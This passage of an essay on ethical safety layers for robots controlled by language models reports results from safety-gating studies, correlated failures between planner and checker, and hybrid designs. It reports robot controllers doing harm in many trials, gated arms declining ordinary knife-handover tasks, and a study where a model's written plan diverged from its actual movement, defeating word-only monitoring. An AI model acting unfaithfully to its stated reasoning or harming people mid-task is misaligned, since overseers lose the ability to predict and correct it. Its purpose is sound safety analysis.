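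A correct answer to a question about safety doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes agents that mentioned obstacles in their written reasoning but ignored them in their plans. It also cites tests in which robot controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks but did something unsafe in 18–28% of attempts. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six current models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Such refusals are useful, but they require little prediction of people, because the harm is explicit in the instruction.

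Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested what current models do when they control a robot arm in *LEASH* (November 2026). Some of their 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks were dangerous from the start. Others became dangerous partway through, such as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the arm is bringing a dumbbell. They also counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

They then added three gates, each using a fast "decision model" that scores safety from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at or below a threshold. The first gate checks the instruction and the second checks each action. The third runs just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. The controller and the gates all receive the same written safety policy. The table shows how often each robot did harm.

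| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, no gates | Simulation, with gates | Physical arm, no gates | Physical arm, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
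| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The gates clearly help, but the zero-harm results for the physical arm come from only 13 runs each. A robot that did harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without doing any.

With the gates in place, the four harmless physical robots each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. All four failed at the same two, moving a cleaver around someone's hand and handing someone a small knife. Some lifted the arm and then declined, while others put the knife down far from the hand. Two of the robots ran GPT models, which rarely declined such tasks in simulation. The real robots could stop when they should, but they could not do useful work right next to a person, which an ethical layer requires if the robot has to step into someone's path.

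### Speed, consistency and inspection

The first Bristol robot ran thirty simulations in half a second. When Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model as the gate, each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks. *VoLo* (2026) describes a robot whose vision-language model checks progress every five seconds. The woman in the hall reaches the door in 4.8 seconds, so she could enter, cross the hall and fall between two checks.

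The decision models are much faster. With them, the gates added about four seconds to a four-minute task, or less than half a second per check. A check that fast would fit within the 1.8 seconds the robot has in the hall. But a gate can only accept or reject what the slower planner proposes, so the planner still has to generate the option of standing in the doorway. Models small enough to run on the robot avoid network delays, but Jindal and colleagues found that they were generally worse at judging danger.

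A language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, whereas a simulation module that uses simple geometry always gives the same answer for the same positions. Rearranging the prompt cut one of Zhang and Soh's models' average error in predicting people's trust from 0.211 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers can use this variation to find a minimum for the model's error. If three descriptions of the same scene give the woman a 60%, 75% and 90% chance of opening the door, at least one answer must be off by 15 points or more, so by the score-gap condition the robot shouldn't rely on a lead of less than 30 points between two actions. Agreement between answers is less informative, since both language models agreed on all 56 wrong answers about personal space.

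A model with billions of parameters has no list of assumptions that someone can read, and such a list is the hardest thing to replace. An engineer who reads that the Bristol layer treats everyone as ignorant of the danger can see at once that it will misjudge the technician. The formal proofs about the Bristol layer did not cover its human model, so using a language model instead would not invalidate them, but there would be more of the robot's behaviour that the proofs would not cover.

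The large model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it chooses an action. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) tested a robot model that produces both words and movements. Editing the model's internal state made its written plan name the other arm, but the movement it generated still used the original one, so someone monitoring only the words would have predicted the wrong movement. A log like the Bristol group's ethical black box would be stronger evidence, provided the ethical layer obtains predictions from the model as well as a verdict.

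### Whether a general model is enough

The argument for dropping domain-limited models is that their designers leave situations out. Nobody programming a robot to fetch and carry would think to list the combination of a phone and a bowl of water, or of a hot pan and outstretched hands. Once the woman explains why she is refusing a tablet, a language model can also tell which of the six reasons applies, which the Andersons' robot could not do. It can recognize that the soda-can operator's story about a gift may be false. It also keeps working when the domain changes, as when refugees start coming down the road. General models are also improving quickly, while a domain-limited model improves only when someone revises it.

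One reason to keep a simple model as well is that a large model used as a check may repeat the planner's mistakes. Suppose the robot's planner proposes something harmful in 10% of tasks, and a separate check misses one in ten of those proposals. If the two fail independently, 1% of tasks end in harm. But if half of the planner's mistakes are misreadings of the scene that the check repeats, such as taking a glass door for open space, more than 5% of tasks end in harm. Two large models trained on similar data and shown the same pictures are likely to share some mistakes, while a distance sensor with a fixed stopping rule fails for other reasons.

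The developers do not yet trust their models that far either. Google DeepMind tells users of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the previous version of its reasoning model, not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport, which excludes much of what care robots and driverless cars do.

A simple backstop can usually only stop the robot. It would not have helped with the phone in the water, since the arm's speed and position were safe. The two kinds of model overlap very little in what they cover, which is a reason to combine them rather than choose one.

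### Combining the two

Most current designs combine a large learned model with more specialized systems and assign each a different task. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a large model that reasons about whether an action makes sense, above a separate system that prevents collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Zhang and Soh recommend a similar division for models of people, in which a language model would predict decisions, such as whether someone will accept help, and a geometric model would predict movement.

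In Zhu and colleagues' system, the third gate uses ordinary code to detect when the robot is about to open its gripper or pour. The gate then pauses the robot, and the decision model judges the scene only at these pauses. The code is easy to check, but it covers just those two operations. In the governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut built, the final decision instead depends on whether a risk score exceeds a fixed threshold. The score also accounts for the language model's uncertainty. An engineer can verify that the arm stops when the score exceeds the threshold, but not that the score is right.

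A hybrid can also make beliefs explicit. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who improved language models' theory of mind by keeping a separate written record of what each character believes. An investigator could read and correct this record even if the language model using it remains opaque.

The large model can also do its slow work in advance. Sermanet and colleagues had language models write safety rules from thousands of imagined scenes, and insisted that people review and edit the rules before use. A factory could do the same when the builders take up the floor at noon. The large model would have hours to work out that returning staff will expect a floor, and a person could approve a temporary rule to warn anyone who heads for the left door. This would in effect give the robot a domain-limited model for that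 afternoon, so when the woman walks in, it would need only her position, her direction and the rule.

Designers still have to decide which part prevails when the two disagree. Sermanet and colleagues proposed, but did not build, an independent "safety brain" that could block any command the main model sends to the robot's body. If any layer can stop the robot, each added layer brings more false alarms, which can keep a robot from doing its job, as with the arms that would not work near a hand. A collision rule that always prevailed would also block the rescue in Winfield's example of the hole. To allow the rescue, designers have to let a prediction about the person override the collision rule and specify in advance how certain that prediction must be.
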